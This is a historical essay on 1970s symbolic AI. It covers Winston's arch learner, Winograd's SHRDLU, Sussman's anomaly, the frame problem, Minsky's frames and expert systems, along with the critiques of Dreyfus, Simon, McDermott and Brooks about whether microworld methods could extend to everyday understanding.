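4. In the fourth scene a wedge lies across the uprights, and this is an arch. The program replaces "brick" in that position with a broader class that includes both bricks and wedges.

Winston called the second and third scenes near misses. A near miss fails to be an arch because of one small difference, so the program can identify the relation responsible. This differed greatly from the theories of learning that Minsky and Papert complained about, in which behaviour changes gradually over long sequences of repetition and reward. They pointed out that a child who hears once that the elephants in Brazil have two trunks may remember the remark a year later and indignantly deny it.

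The program could learn so quickly because it began with a great deal:

- kinds of object, such as brick and wedge, and the broader classes that contain them;
- properties of an object, such as its size and whether it is standing or lying;
- relations of position, such as left of, right of, above and in front of;
- relations of contact, such as supporting and touching;
- the relation between a whole and its parts;
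- rules for comparing two networks, and for deciding which difference matters most;
- the "must" and "must not" forms of a relation.

Winston chose these primitives, and they already included everything that distinguishes an arch from a pile. The teacher chose the scenes and their order. The program then determined which of the listed relations were essential, which were forbidden and which did not matter. This was real learning, and an advance on Evans's analogy program, which did not improve with experience. But it worked because the list was short. If a description contained a thousand facts about each scene, two scenes would almost never differ in only one important respect, and the program could not identify which difference mattered. It also could not learn a concept that depended on something missing from the list, such as whether people can walk through the arch.

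### SHRDLU follows an order

SHRDLU, which Winograd wrote between 1968 and 1970, had no vision. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) told readers to think of the program as having a robot "eye", so its memory held the shape, size, colour and position of every object from the start. A screen showed the table and a simulated hand. The user typed in ordinary English, using a vocabulary of about 200 words, and the program took 5 to 20 seconds to respond to a sentence.

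The published dialogue begins with "pick up a big red block", while the large red block has a green one on top of it.

The program looks up each word in its dictionary. Its grammar is a set of procedures, one for each type of phrase. The noun-phrase procedure looks for certain parts in a fixed order. In "a big red block", it finds the article "a", the adjectives "big" and "red", and the noun "block". It also accepts a number before the adjectives, or a description such as "which supports a pyramid" at the end.

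**Meaning.** Once the grammar has a possible phrase, a second set of procedures turns it into instructions for finding the object. For "a red block" the instructions are roughly these:

- (GOAL (IS ?X BLOCK))
- (GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X RED))

The first line selects a block and calls it X, and the second checks whether X is red. If it is not, the program returns to the first line and selects another block. The word "big" adds a condition on size. Verbs have procedures too. Picking up one object means grasping it and raising the hand, but "pick up all of your toys" means putting them away in the box.

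SHRDLU has now turned the whole sentence into a small program, which it runs. The procedure for grasping checks that the block is movable and that the hand is empty. The green block is in the way, so the program finds a free space and moves it there. The hand then lifts the red block, and the program prints "OK".

The three stages can overlap. In a later command, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the phrase "the blue pyramid on the block" could refer to a pyramid that is already on a block. The program tries this reading first. Since "the" requires a particular object, the program searches the scene for a blue pyramid on a block. It finds none, so it returns to the grammar and reads "on the block in the box" as the place where the pyramid should go. Winograd considered this interaction between grammar, meaning and knowledge of the scene the most important part of the design.

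### Reference and reasons

SHRDLU also used earlier sentences to interpret new ones. The user's second command was "grasp the pyramid". The table held three pyramids, and SHRDLU replied, "I DON'T UNDERSTAND WHICH PYRAMID YOU MEAN." Three sentences later the user asked what "the pyramid" was supported by. SHRDLU had just mentioned a pyramid in one of its answers, so it took the phrase to mean that one and answered "THE BOX".

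The dictionary entry for "one" is a procedure that searches the conversation for a suitable noun. In "a big red block and a little one", it interprets "a little one" as a little red block, not a "little big red block". Another rule is based on the assumption that people don't ask questions they have just answered. If a user asks whether there is a green block on the table and then asks "What color is it?", the program takes "it" to mean the table.

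SHRDLU's grammar could handle sentences that people find difficult, such as "does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" John Copeland admits in *SHRDLU the Robot*, a web page with a version of the dialogue from his 1993 textbook, that he needed rather longer for this question than the program's twenty seconds.

When the program moved a block, it kept part of the chain of goals that had led to the move, so it could answer questions about its reasons. When the user asked why it had picked up a small green pyramid, it answered "TO GET RID OF IT". For each further "why" question, it gave the next goal up the chain. It had gotten rid of the pyramid to clear the red cube underneath, cleared the cube to put it on a large green cube, and done that to build a stack. At the top of the chain, it answered "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". To answer a "how" question,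 the program went down the chain and listed the steps that made up the action.

### "Do I own the box?"

The user could also give SHRDLU new facts and words. After the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program reported that there were none on the table, and then built one.

In the best-known exchange of this kind, the user says that the blue pyramid "is mine" and that he owns "blocks which are not red" but nothing that supports a pyramid. The program replies "I UNDERSTAND" to each statement. When he asks "do I own the box?", it answers "NO", because the box contains a pyramid and the program treats a box as supporting whatever it contains. When he asks whether he owns anything in the box, it answers "YES, TWO THINGS: THE BLUE BLOCK AND THE BLUE PYRAMID."

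The program had turned the user's statement into two rules, one for proving that he owns something and one for proving that he doesn't, and it combined these rules correctly with its facts about the scene. But Winograd's original thesis has the same exchange with "like" in place of "own". There the user says that the blue pyramid is "nice" and that he likes blocks which are not red, and Winograd reported the same answers, for the same reasons. A person knows that owning a block is very different from liking it, because an owner can sell the block and nobody else may take it. In these exchanges, the program used either verb only to link the user to a list of objects. Herbert Simon later used the example to ask what the program understood about owning.

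SHRDLU's knowledge of blocks also had odd gaps. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, it answered "I DON'T KNOW". It answered such questions by looking for an example in the scene, and there was none. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried and failed. Its procedures for moving blocks determined what was possible, but it could not examine them to answer questions.

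Winograd acknowledged what SHRDLU lacked, using the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". "It" probably means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and the bottle if he has just asked for the furniture polish. To tell which, a listener has to work out what the speaker wants and know what tools and polish are for. SHRDLU had only the most primitive version of this ability, such as the rule about questions people have already answered.

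According to the thesis, the program used about 67,000 words of computer memory before any conversation began. The grammar and general rules for meaning in English took up 22,500 of these, the dictionary and procedures for the blocks world 16,500, and the description of the particular scene 2,500. The rest was general-purpose software. The parts specific to the blocks world therefore used almost as much memory as the general English parts, though a program about a new subject could have reused the English parts.

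### Three blocks and two goals

SHRDLU planned by breaking a goal into smaller goals and achieving each in turn. Gerald Sussman, who had worked with Winograd and Charniak on its planning language, described a more ambitious program, HACKER, in his 1973 doctoral thesis. HACKER wrote its own procedures for stacking blocks and repaired them when they failed. This approach fit Minsky and Papert's view, put forward two years earlier, that solving new problems ultimately requires an agent to write and debug new procedures. Sussman also found a simple case, later known as Sussman's anomaly, in which taking goals one at a time fails.

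Block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The hand can move only one block at a time, and the block it moves must have nothing on top of it. The two goals are to have A on B and B on C, which together make a tower.

| First goal | Moves that achieve it | What the second goal then requires |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | Put C on the table, then put A on B | To move B onto C, take A off B, which undoes the first goal |
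| B on C | Put B on C, which is still on A | To move A onto B, take B off C, which undoes the first goal |

A planner that cannot undo a goal it has achieved gets stuck in both cases. A planner that can undo goals and achieve them again eventually builds the tower, but it needs five moves if it starts with A on B and seven if it starts with B on C. The shortest plan takes three moves: put C on the table, put B on C, and put A on B. The first and third moves serve the goal of getting A onto B, and the second achieves the other goal, so a planner that completes one goal before starting the next cannot find this plan.

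SHRDLU's answer about how it built its stack suggests a way around the difficulty. It put the bottom block on the table first, then added the others from the bottom up. The same rule solves Sussman's problem, because it adds the goal of having C on the table and puts it first. But the rule applies only to towers, and somebody would have to find a new one for each new kind of task. Earl Sacerdoti's 1975 planner, NOAH, took the more general approach of leaving steps unordered until they conflicted. Much more capable planning methods followed in later decades.

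The anomaly is a good example of what Papert had said experiments were for. Three blocks were enough to disprove the natural assumption that a planner can treat goals separately and then join the results. This result also applies outside the blocks world, because goals interfere with one another in cooking, building and scheduling. The successful plans are harder to transfer because they depend on knowing exactly what every move does and on nothing changing unless the hand moves it, both of which the programmer had guaranteed.

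### The reception around 1972

The work found readers well beyond the laboratory. A rewritten version of Winograd's thesis appeared as the January 1972 issue of *Cognitive Psychology* (Winograd, 1973), where it filled 191 pages, and it also came out as a book. In his 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill criticized most of the field but saw SHRDLU as one of the few hopeful signs. The course notes *Winograd's SHRDLU* quote a later, unnamed writer who considered the program "head and shoulders above" others in conversation and thought that it really understood its tabletop world.

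This enthusiasm was understandable. Earlier programs that seemed to converse mostly relied on tricks. ELIZA, the best known, imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's words and reacting to a few keywords such as "mother". SHRDLU's answers about the blocks could be wrong, so it was significant when they were right. Winograd himself warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because a programmer can choose a problem that some special-purpose trick will solve. He thought a model of broader significance had to cover a wide range of what people mean by understanding.

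The published dialogue is limited evidence of what Winograd's program, SHRDLU, could do. Winograd chose its 44 inputs to demonstrate particular features. His thesis set a harder standard, under which a person who knew nothing about the system could type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. Because he arranged the dialogue himself, it can't show how close SHRDLU came to meeting that standard. Waltz's evidence was better in one respect, because he ran his program on many drawings, including some with missing lines, and reported which features it couldn't handle. Both men tested their programs in the blocks world they had built them for.

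Researchers nevertheless expected the methods to work beyond the blocks world. In the preface to his thesis, Winograd wrote that language, vision, mathematical problem solving and game playing all faced a similar problem of combining large amounts of knowledge in a flexible system. He expected advances in AI to some day unite these areas in computers that could understand what people told them and do it intelligently. He also wrote that his language programs did not depend on any special subject matter and had already been adapted to other uses. On that view, the next step was to extend the programs to more subjects.

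## Attempts to extend and combine the programs, 1971–1980

In June 1973, *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) listed tests that would take the MIT laboratory's programs beyond toy blocks. Minsky and Papert wrote that they would be surprised if any of these took as much as three years to pass. In the main test, a person tells a robot that a circuit board probably has a bad diode, perhaps the third in the row on the left, and asks it to check the part and replace it. The robot has no diagram of the board, and the person may use any wording that a human technician would find clear.

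The vision programs would have to handle curves, stripes and highlights to pass, and the language programs would have to handle "I think" and "probably". Minsky and Papert raised the worry that there might be millions of such sub-problems. They guessed that intelligence has fewer subsystems than an Apollo moon mission, and that their laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them. They had made much the same guess in 1970, when they called the list of common-sense concepts "only large".

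R. Woodham proposed another test, a robot that makes coffee, and argued explicitly that skills would transfer between tasks. He wrote that watching coffee rise in a cup takes the same skills as lining up two edges in an assembly job, and that stirring is much like turning a screwdriver. He planned to start with flat-sided cups and pots so that he could begin at once.

### What became of SHRDLU

Several people were working on extensions of SHRDLU that summer. Students were rewriting parts of it in a newer programming language so that it could reason about hypothetical situations. A. Rubin was studying tenses, where a program needs some reasoning to tell "I see my advisor Thursday" from "I see my advisor Thursdays". Drew McDermott was writing a separate program, TOPLE, to interpret statements about a similar small world. If someone "went over to the chandelier", TOPLE was supposed to infer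 that he was now standing on the floor beneath it. Its input was in logical notation, and McDermott hoped to attach the program to SHRDLU later.

Three months later, the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Intelligent Automata and Micro-Automation* (1973) defended microworlds as the right method for a young field, which has to simplify to isolate elementary phenomena, and gave SHRDLU as a good example. It also acknowledged that several people's work on adding to SHRDLU "has not gone very far" because the details of the original program were so complex. The schedule had slipped as well. In June the researchers had expected to pass the diode test within three years, but in September they scheduled the connection between the repair robot and a program that understands English for December 1977.

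They blame the program rather than the method, but the two are hard to separate. SHRDLU kept its knowledge in procedures that called one another, and Winograd considered the close interaction between grammar, meaning and the scene its most important feature. That interaction may also have made the program hard for anyone else to extend.

Winograd did not really try to extend SHRDLU. According to Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, Winograd had stopped work on it and begun a new system on entirely different principles, although nobody had shown in print that the old one was fundamentally wrong. Wilks partly blamed fashion. He repeated a professor's joke that the field had an affair with somebody's work every year or two, and ended each affair with as little reason as it had begun.

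Wilks saw obstacles to extending SHRDLU. Its definition of "pick up" is a procedure for grasping an object and raising the hand, which does not help it interpret "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". He also doubted that its rules could distinguish a wooden block from a mental block. But he granted that nobody had shown that SHRDLU could not acquire such abilities.

The general approach did work on at least one other subject. William Woods's LUNAR answered geologists' questions about the rocks astronauts had brought back from the moon, such as the average concentration of aluminium in a certain type of rock. Woods and Winograd both argued that their systems were essentially equivalent, and Wilks thought LUNAR one of the most robust in actual use. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) explained that both programs could handle a wide range of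 language because they kept to a very narrow subject. LUNAR had many samples to search, but only a few kinds of fact about each. Its success is good evidence that the approach suits small, closed subjects, but provides very little evidence about whether it would work for ordinary conversation.

### Which extensions anyone tried

The clearest case of a failed extension involves an older program, Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT (1964), which solved school algebra problems stated in English. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as the name of an unknown quantity and could not connect it with a question about how many people buy things from Tom. In his master's thesis, Charniak tried to extend Bobrow's work to more realistic physics problems. He found that they depended on facts so obvious that no program contained them, such as that a person can pull with a string but can't push with one,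 and that pushing an object changes its speed first and its position only as a result.

Robots had a similar difficulty. Between 1968 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute experimented with Shakey, a robot on wheels that planned its own routes. At its best, it could work only among a few simple wooden blocks, in rooms with carefully painted baseboards that showed it where the walls met the floor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the project, wrote in 1976 that responsible scientists thought a robot that could do anything meaningful in normal human surroundings was probably at least several decades away.

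By 1973 the extensions of SHRDLU, and the plan to combine microworlds, had reached very different stages:

| Extension | State of the work in 1973 |
|---|---|
| SHRDLU as an English "front end" for other programs | Working, but within SHRDLU's original abilities |
| New elements and features for SHRDLU | Several people had tried and had not got far |
| SHRDLU extended by explanations in English | A milestone for the future |
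| A collection of everyday microworlds, knit together | Proposed since 1970, but not among the projects listed in June 1973 |

The case for microworlds depended most on combining them. In 1971 Minsky and Papert expected no great difficulty in joining the blocks world to a microworld about what structures are for. Two years later, they still listed a similar goal as a future milestone: telling a blocks program, in English, a good strategy for putting things in boxes.

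So there were few real failures. Papert's argument against Dreyfus implies that a few unsuccessful small projects are weak evidence that a method has reached its limit. Winograd's decision to start again is probably stronger evidence, since nobody knew better what extending SHRDLU would involve.

### A present for Jack

Charniak thought the best way to build a theory of everyday knowledge was to analyze story fragments exhaustively. In one, it is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet go to a store to get presents. Janet decides to get a top. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a top and "will make you take it back".

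What does "it" refer to? The last object mentioned is the top that Jack already owns, so a rule that picks the most recent candidate gets the answer wrong. Readers see immediately that Penny means the new top. To reach that answer, a program would need to know roughly the following, none of which is in the story:

- People give presents to someone whose birthday it is, so these presents are for Jack.
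- Janet intends to buy the top and give it to him, not keep it.
- A child who has one top usually doesn't want another, though the same child may be glad of more marbles.
- Someone who doesn't want a present can often have it returned to the store.
- Stores take back things that people have just bought, which rules out a top Jack has had for some time.
- Penny mentions the return in order to persuade Janet to choose something else.

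In his doctoral thesis, Charniak proposed storing such knowledge in "demons", small programs that wait for a particular word or event. If a person might not like a present, one demon watched for any mention of returning it to the store. If it found one, it recorded the person's dislike as the reason.

Charniak then changed the story so that Janet says she has decided on a top, and Penny replies only that Jack will make her take it back. Nothing has suggested that Jack might not like a top, so nothing activates the demon. But readers still understand from Penny's remark that he doesn't want one. Charniak therefore changed the rule to activate the demon whenever a person might *get* a present.

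This rule is also easy to defeat. If Jack's mother makes Janet take the top back because it cost too much, the demon will wrongly record that Jack didn't like it. Charniak knew he could keep constructing such variations, and he wanted a rule that would account for all of them. The new demon also has to check every story that mentions a present, alongside any demons for presents that break, get lost or turn up late. After several such repairs, nobody could tell whether the exceptions were running out.

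### What a move leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described a related difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. The problem is how a program can infer what an action leaves unchanged without a separate statement for every fact that stays the same.

Suppose a program stores the facts that block A is red, that A is on the table and that block C is in the box. The hand then puts A on B. From a rule about this action, the program can infer that A is now on B. The rule does not logically imply that A is still red or that C is still in the box, so the programmer has to add statements such as "moving a block does not change its colour". Four kinds of action and five kinds of property require at most 20 of these statements. A thousand of each could require a million, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

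SHRDLU used the opposite convention, keeping every fact unless a rule erased it. Minsky and Papert had warned against the alternative of recomputing the relations between all subsets of the objects after every change. Ten objects have 1,024 subsets, and forty have about a trillion.

The convention is safe as long as the programmer has listed everything that each action changes. This is easy in the blocks world, because the programmer invented the actions and nothing moves unless the hand moves it. In a kitchen, someone who moves a tray also moves the cups on it and may spill one. Minsky and Papert noted that if someone paints an object and then moves it, the program should keep the fact that it is painted. That is correct if the paint is dry, but moving the object while the paint is wet may smear it and leave some on the hand. A programmer can add a rule about wet paint, but only after thinking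 of it. This problem does not show up in the blocks world because the list of side effects there is complete.

### Three blocks, thirteen arrangements

Sussman's problem with the tower involved only three blocks. If all that matters is which block stands on which, three blocks have 13 possible arrangements. There are six ways to stack them in a single tower, six ways to make a tower of two and leave the other block on the table, and one way to leave all three on the table. A planner can solve any problem of this size by trying everything, but the number of arrangements grows very quickly:

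| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to check them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | far less than a thousandth of a second |
| 5 | 501 | half a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | about a minute |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | about ten million years |

In his 1973 report, Lighthill named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program's store of knowledge grows, he argued, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows explosively, so a method that works on a small store will fail on a large one. He thought programs did well mainly where people had put in detailed knowledge of a particular problem. British support for AI research fell sharply after the report.

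The combinatorial explosion is real, but it only rules out methods that try the combinations. A program that builds every tower from the bottom up can handle twenty blocks almost as easily as three. Waltz's program is an even better counterexample, because a larger catalogue of labels made its search easier. But someone had to work out the right knowledge for each of these tasks by hand. Lighthill's argument is strongest against a general method that has to search a large and varied body of knowledge without task-specific guidance, and understanding ordinary life seemed to require such a method.

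### "Has not proved straightforward"

Patrick Winston had succeeded Minsky as head of the MIT laboratory by June 1975, when he submitted its next major funding request. In *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency*, Winston (1976) wrote that AI had done well in tightly constrained domains and that Winograd's program had astonished everyone. But he added that extending this kind of ability to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward", and he thought the time had come to treat the difficulties as central issues.

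Minsky and Papert had claimed a very firm understanding of the blocks-world problems in vision and wanted to apply it to natural scenes. Two years later, Winston wrote that understanding the real world takes a different set of primitives from the line trackers that suit blocks. He left open whether Waltz's way of combining evidence might transfer, but thereby conceded that the descriptions it worked on did not.

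Winograd was harsher in a 1976 paper on language comprehension. The programs of the late 1960s and early 1970s, he wrote, were much too literal. They built a sentence's meaning out of its words, whereas a listener takes the words as hints and works out a meaning that fits them. In his view, this made the programs "brittle". They could handle a tightly specified subject in an artificially formal conversation, but they were weak on ordinary speech, which is full of fragments and unnoticed metaphors.

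### Frames for rooms and parties

The MIT researchers had begun looking for a better way to store everyday knowledge before Winston's proposal. In 1973 they were puzzling over sentences such as "a bird can fly". People mean that a typical bird can fly, not that every bird can, since ostriches and birds with broken wings cannot, and what is typical depends on the subject. Wilks made a similar point with the sentence "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". Readers take "several" to mean women because people who have been shot tend to fall, whereas an unsupported object in a blocks world with gravity must fall.

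Minsky's answer, circulated in 1974, was the frame, a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as being in a certain kind of living room or going to a child's birthday party. (It is unrelated to the frame problem.) The top levels of a frame are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for the details. Each slot can set conditions on what may fill it, and usually has a default that the program uses until it has other information.

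Minsky's frame for a birthday party includes slots for the guests' clothes, the games, the cake and the present, which must please the host. This condition leads a program reading about Jack to check whether he would like a top before Penny says anything, and lets it connect her remark with the present Janet is planning to buy. The program no longer needs a separate demon for every way the subject might come up.

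Frames improved on the blocks world because they allowed for exceptions and let a program fill in what a story left out. But a program still had to select the right frame and detect when a situation no longer fit it, as when a party turned into a quarrel or a trip to the hospital. Minsky acknowledged that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them. People still had to write the frames, and nobody knew how many would be needed to cover ordinary life.

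### Expert systems

Other researchers kept working in narrow domains but stopped claiming that this was a step toward general intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the DENDRAL project, called this work "knowledge engineering". DENDRAL worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and programs like it became known as expert systems.

One of the most impressive was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford and described in 1976. It diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs for them. Its knowledge consisted of rules that linked a few conditions to a conclusion. According to one rule, if a bacterium from the blood is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weakened, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.6) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In 90% of the cases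 that a panel reviewed, most judges considered MYCIN's decisions the same as their own or just as good.

An expert system has the same closed structure as a microworld. The programmer decides in advance which facts can matter, so MYCIN needs no facts about birthday presents or wet paint. The important difference is the target problem. SHRDLU's blocks stood in for everything people talk about, so its success with them was valuable mainly if it transferred to other subjects. MYCIN's target problem was treating certain infections, and the judges could test it on that directly.

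In 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called R1 to check customers' orders for its VAX computers and work out how the components should fit together. But even a successful expert system could depend on judgments from outside its rules. A physician had to enter how seriously ill a patient was before MYCIN could determine whether to recommend a powerful but dangerous drug.

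## What critics said had gone wrong, and the replies, 1972–1992

The builders of expert systems no longer aimed at general intelligence, so they did not need to explain why SHRDLU had not led to it. Researchers who kept the old goal did need an explanation, because it would determine what to try next. Building more microworlds would help if the existing ones had merely been too few and too small, but not if simplifying the world in this way removed what the researchers wanted to study.

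Hubert Dreyfus published the first edition of *What Computers Can't Do* in January 1972. The AI researcher Bruce Buchanan complained in a review that it ignored the previous five years of work and dwelt on early translation programs. Dreyfus answered in the introduction to the 1979 edition, where he went through the programs that defenders of the field had called breakthroughs.

### Whether microworlds add up

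Minsky and Papert had once discussed the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing, so that it drops its meat. They pointed out that simplifying the English does not help a program with this story. A program given only CROW HAS MEAT and FOX SAYS "YOU HAVE A LOVELY VOICE" still needs knowledge of flattery to determine whether the fox admires the voice. They therefore imagined a "micro-theory" of flattery, a collection of facts and procedures about when to expect it, what forms it takes and what follows from it. They added that such a theory would be very hard to write for a machine that did not already know that people speak for reasons other than to inform, and almost impossible for one with no concept of a purpose.

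Dreyfus thought that they had refuted their own plan. His argument, as he set it out in *What Computers Can't Do*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A microworld is a domain that a researcher can analyze in isolation.
2. Nobody can understand flattery without understanding purposes and intentions, which run through everything else that people do. Bargaining and owning are no different.
3. Business, the theatre and mathematics are therefore not pieces from which someone could assemble the everyday world. Each is a special way of taking part in a shared world that the participants already understand.
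4. A set of facts about blocks leaves that shared world out. It is not a small piece of the everyday world, and no number of such sets will add up to it.

Hubert Dreyfus defined a world as "an organized body of objects, purposes, skills, and practices" through which people's activities make sense. He wrote that blocks are part of a children's world, but that there is no such thing as a blocks world.

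Researchers had taken the hope of adding pieces together from physics. Winograd had written that he was looking for the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge and the "forces" that act on it. Dreyfus agreed that physicists can begin with simple, isolated systems and complicate them step by step, but he thought this was possible because all physical phenomena presumably come from lawlike relations among the same basic elements. An astronomer, for example, can calculate a nearly correct orbit for Mars from the sun's pull alone, then use the same law to correct for Jupiter's much weaker pull. Bargaining has no such first approximation. If owning and wanting are left out, Janet's offer of a lollipop for a ball is just a child holding out a lollipop. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later claimed more generally that it is false to assume "there must be a theory of every domain", in a passage that *Intelligence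 without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces.

Papert had already given the best reply in 1968, with a pair of equations in which each unknown depends on the other and a schoolchild can find both. In the same way, theories of owning, wanting and bargaining may each need the other two, but that does not prevent someone from writing all three together. Dreyfus's conclusion that microworlds cannot be combined and extended therefore does not follow from their dependence on one another. His definition of a world does not support this conclusion either, because a set of facts and procedures may fail to be a world in his sense and still let a machine talk sensibly about flattery.

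The MIT plan was to finish one small, complete problem-solver at a time and join them afterwards. If every pair of microworlds has to be connected separately, ten microworlds need 45 connections and a hundred need 4,950. If each of the hundred connects only to a common core of shared concepts, a hundred connections are enough. But that core, which includes purposes, beliefs and reasons for speaking, is most of the common-sense knowledge that the microworlds left out to be manageable. Dreyfus correctly argued that success with blocks was no evidence that anyone could build this core, although he was wrong to treat its omission as proof that nobody could.

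### What SHRDLU knew about owning

Herbert Simon had helped to found symbolic AI and did not object to it, but he saw a closely related fault in SHRDLU. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* (1977), he pointed out that SHRDLU worked in a single blocks world with a fixed representation. To obey "pick up a big red block", it needed only to connect "pick up" with a stored procedure and find an object that passed the stored tests for "big", "red" and "block". Simon said he did not mean to belittle this, but he argued that interpretation was fairly straightforward because the program already contained the meanings of its words. A program that understood a new problem would have to create a representation of the problem and then find word meanings that fitted that representation.

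Simon used the exchange about owning as his example. He said SHRDLU tested whether something was owned only by checking for the tag "owned". He would have granted that it understood owning a box if it could remember how it got the box or check for a receipt, and if it responded differently when asked to move a box it owned than when asked to move one it didn't.

Simon got some details wrong. In the published dialogue, the owner is the user, who asks "do I own the box?", and SHRDLU's replies include no claim to own anything. The program also did not rely only on tags, since it inferred from a general rule that the user owned the blue block. Simon's criticism still holds despite these errors, because Winograd could replace "own" with "like" and get the same answers.

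Dreyfus went further, arguing that even a program that passed all of Simon's tests would not understand owning unless it also understood that it could not own anything itself, since it did not belong to a community in which owning makes sense. This addition is weak. Computers' inability to own things is one more fact about ownership, and Dreyfus gave no reason why a program could not use it as well as any other.

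A programmer could implement every one of Simon's tests, but they suggest a more serious problem. To make a program record purchases and refuse to move other people's boxes, the programmer must decide what a receipt is, which facts about it matter and what follows from having one. Somebody has to make those decisions again when the user mentions a borrowed or stolen box. Winston's arch program had also depended on people to make this kind of decision.

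Simon and the psychologist John R. Hayes had tried to automate some of this work. Their program, UNDERSTAND, read the instructions for a puzzle in English, built its own description of the objects and permitted moves, and passed the result to a problem-solver. It addressed the right difficulty, but in an easier case, because the instructions for a puzzle, unlike a story about a birthday present, state nearly everything a solver needs.

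### Wishful names and missing failures

Names of this kind annoyed Drew McDermott, who had once hoped to attach his own program, TOPLE, to SHRDLU. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he called them "wishful mnemonics". He wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question until proven innocent, and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott recommended giving the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

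This test is useful because a program can pass it. If someone replaced SUPPORT with G0034 throughout SHRDLU, an attentive reader could still work out roughly what the symbol stood for. Before the hand grasps an object, the program removes anything that has this relation to it, and when an object moves, the program deletes the relation to its old resting place. If someone replaced "own" instead, nothing in the program's behaviour would lead a reader to think of property. SHRDLU's behaviour therefore justified many of its words for the physical arrangement of blocks, but not its word for owning.

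Dreyfus preferred to argue from the meanings of the words. He wrote that "answer" is an all-or-nothing term, and that a machine that doesn't know it has answered has not answered even a little. Simon was impatient with such disputes. He noted that AI had borrowed words such as "intelligence" from psychology since its beginnings, and said he had no wish for a "barren lexicographic exercise". McDermott's test avoids such an exercise by focusing on what a program does with a symbol.

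McDermott's best-known target was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957. GPS compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation isn't yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal. For each kind of puzzle, a person has to supply the possible situations, the operations, and a table showing which operations reduce which differences. McDermott called GPS "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles" and suggested renaming it the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

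There was a better reason for the name than he allowed. All the methods and knowledge in the earlier Logic Theorist were specific to one branch of logic. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, explain that its builders wanted one system that could model human behaviour in many different domains, rather than a new program for each task. "General" therefore described a real feature of the design, which kept the problem-solving method separate from the facts about any particular problem. It also described a hope that was not fulfilled. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, concludes that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed.

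The name seems less likely to have fooled Newell. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), after the first burst of programs he worked increasingly on finding and overcoming the limitations that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. McDermott's claim that the name caused "needless excitement and distraction" is more plausible for everyone else. The practice also outlived symbolic AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell extended the complaint to the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which she said did not measure a general ability to understand language.

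McDermott's other complaint, which matters more for judging the microworlds, was that AI was "starving for a few carefully documented failures". Paine (2009), in a column also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes McDermott's portrait of a typical researcher, who builds version I of a program, identifies its shortcomings, and then behaves as though he had written version II. This discourages everybody else from writing it.

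This criticism is too harsh as a description of the whole field. Sussman's thesis includes a failure with three blocks that researchers still teach, Charniak kept finding cases that broke his own rules about presents, and Waltz reported what his program could not handle. McDermott himself acknowledged that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work despite the pitfalls, and he expected other fields to have equally bad faults.

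Nobody published a serious attempt to extend a whole program such as SHRDLU, with an account of where it broke and why. This left both sides short of evidence. Defenders had no extended SHRDLU to point to, and Dreyfus relied heavily on brief admissions in grant proposals to support his claim that it could not be extended. Winograd had by then accepted the comparison with alchemy, but he observed that the alchemists' practical experience had supplied the data for a theory of chemistry. Dreyfus agreed that AI might do the same, as long as researchers admitted their failures and learned from them. In the Meaningness retrospective *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, a former participant judges that for decades AI researchers did not test their theories strenuously, and that nearly all of the theories proved false when they did.

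### Robots without a model of the room

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought that microworlds left out the hard part. A programmer who types in that B1 is a red block has already picked the block out from its background, ignored the shadows and scratches, and decided that its colour is worth recording. Brooks considered this work most of intelligence, and the blocks-world researchers had either done it themselves or made it easy. Shakey's builders painted the faces of its blocks in different colours to make the edges stand out. In a demonstration at MIT, a camera and an arm copied a structure of white blocks against a black background. The programs would have failed with a rough surface, a simple curved object or ordinary lighting.

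Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, fairly summarizes Brooks's conclusion. AI researchers had invented tidy formal descriptions, assumed that the senses would somehow deliver them, and then studied planning and learning inside the descriptions. Brooks thought these assumptions were so false that relaxing them step by step could not bring them closer to reality. If that is right, Minsky and Papert's comparison with the engineer fails, because an engineer can ignore friction at first only if adding it back later improves the model.

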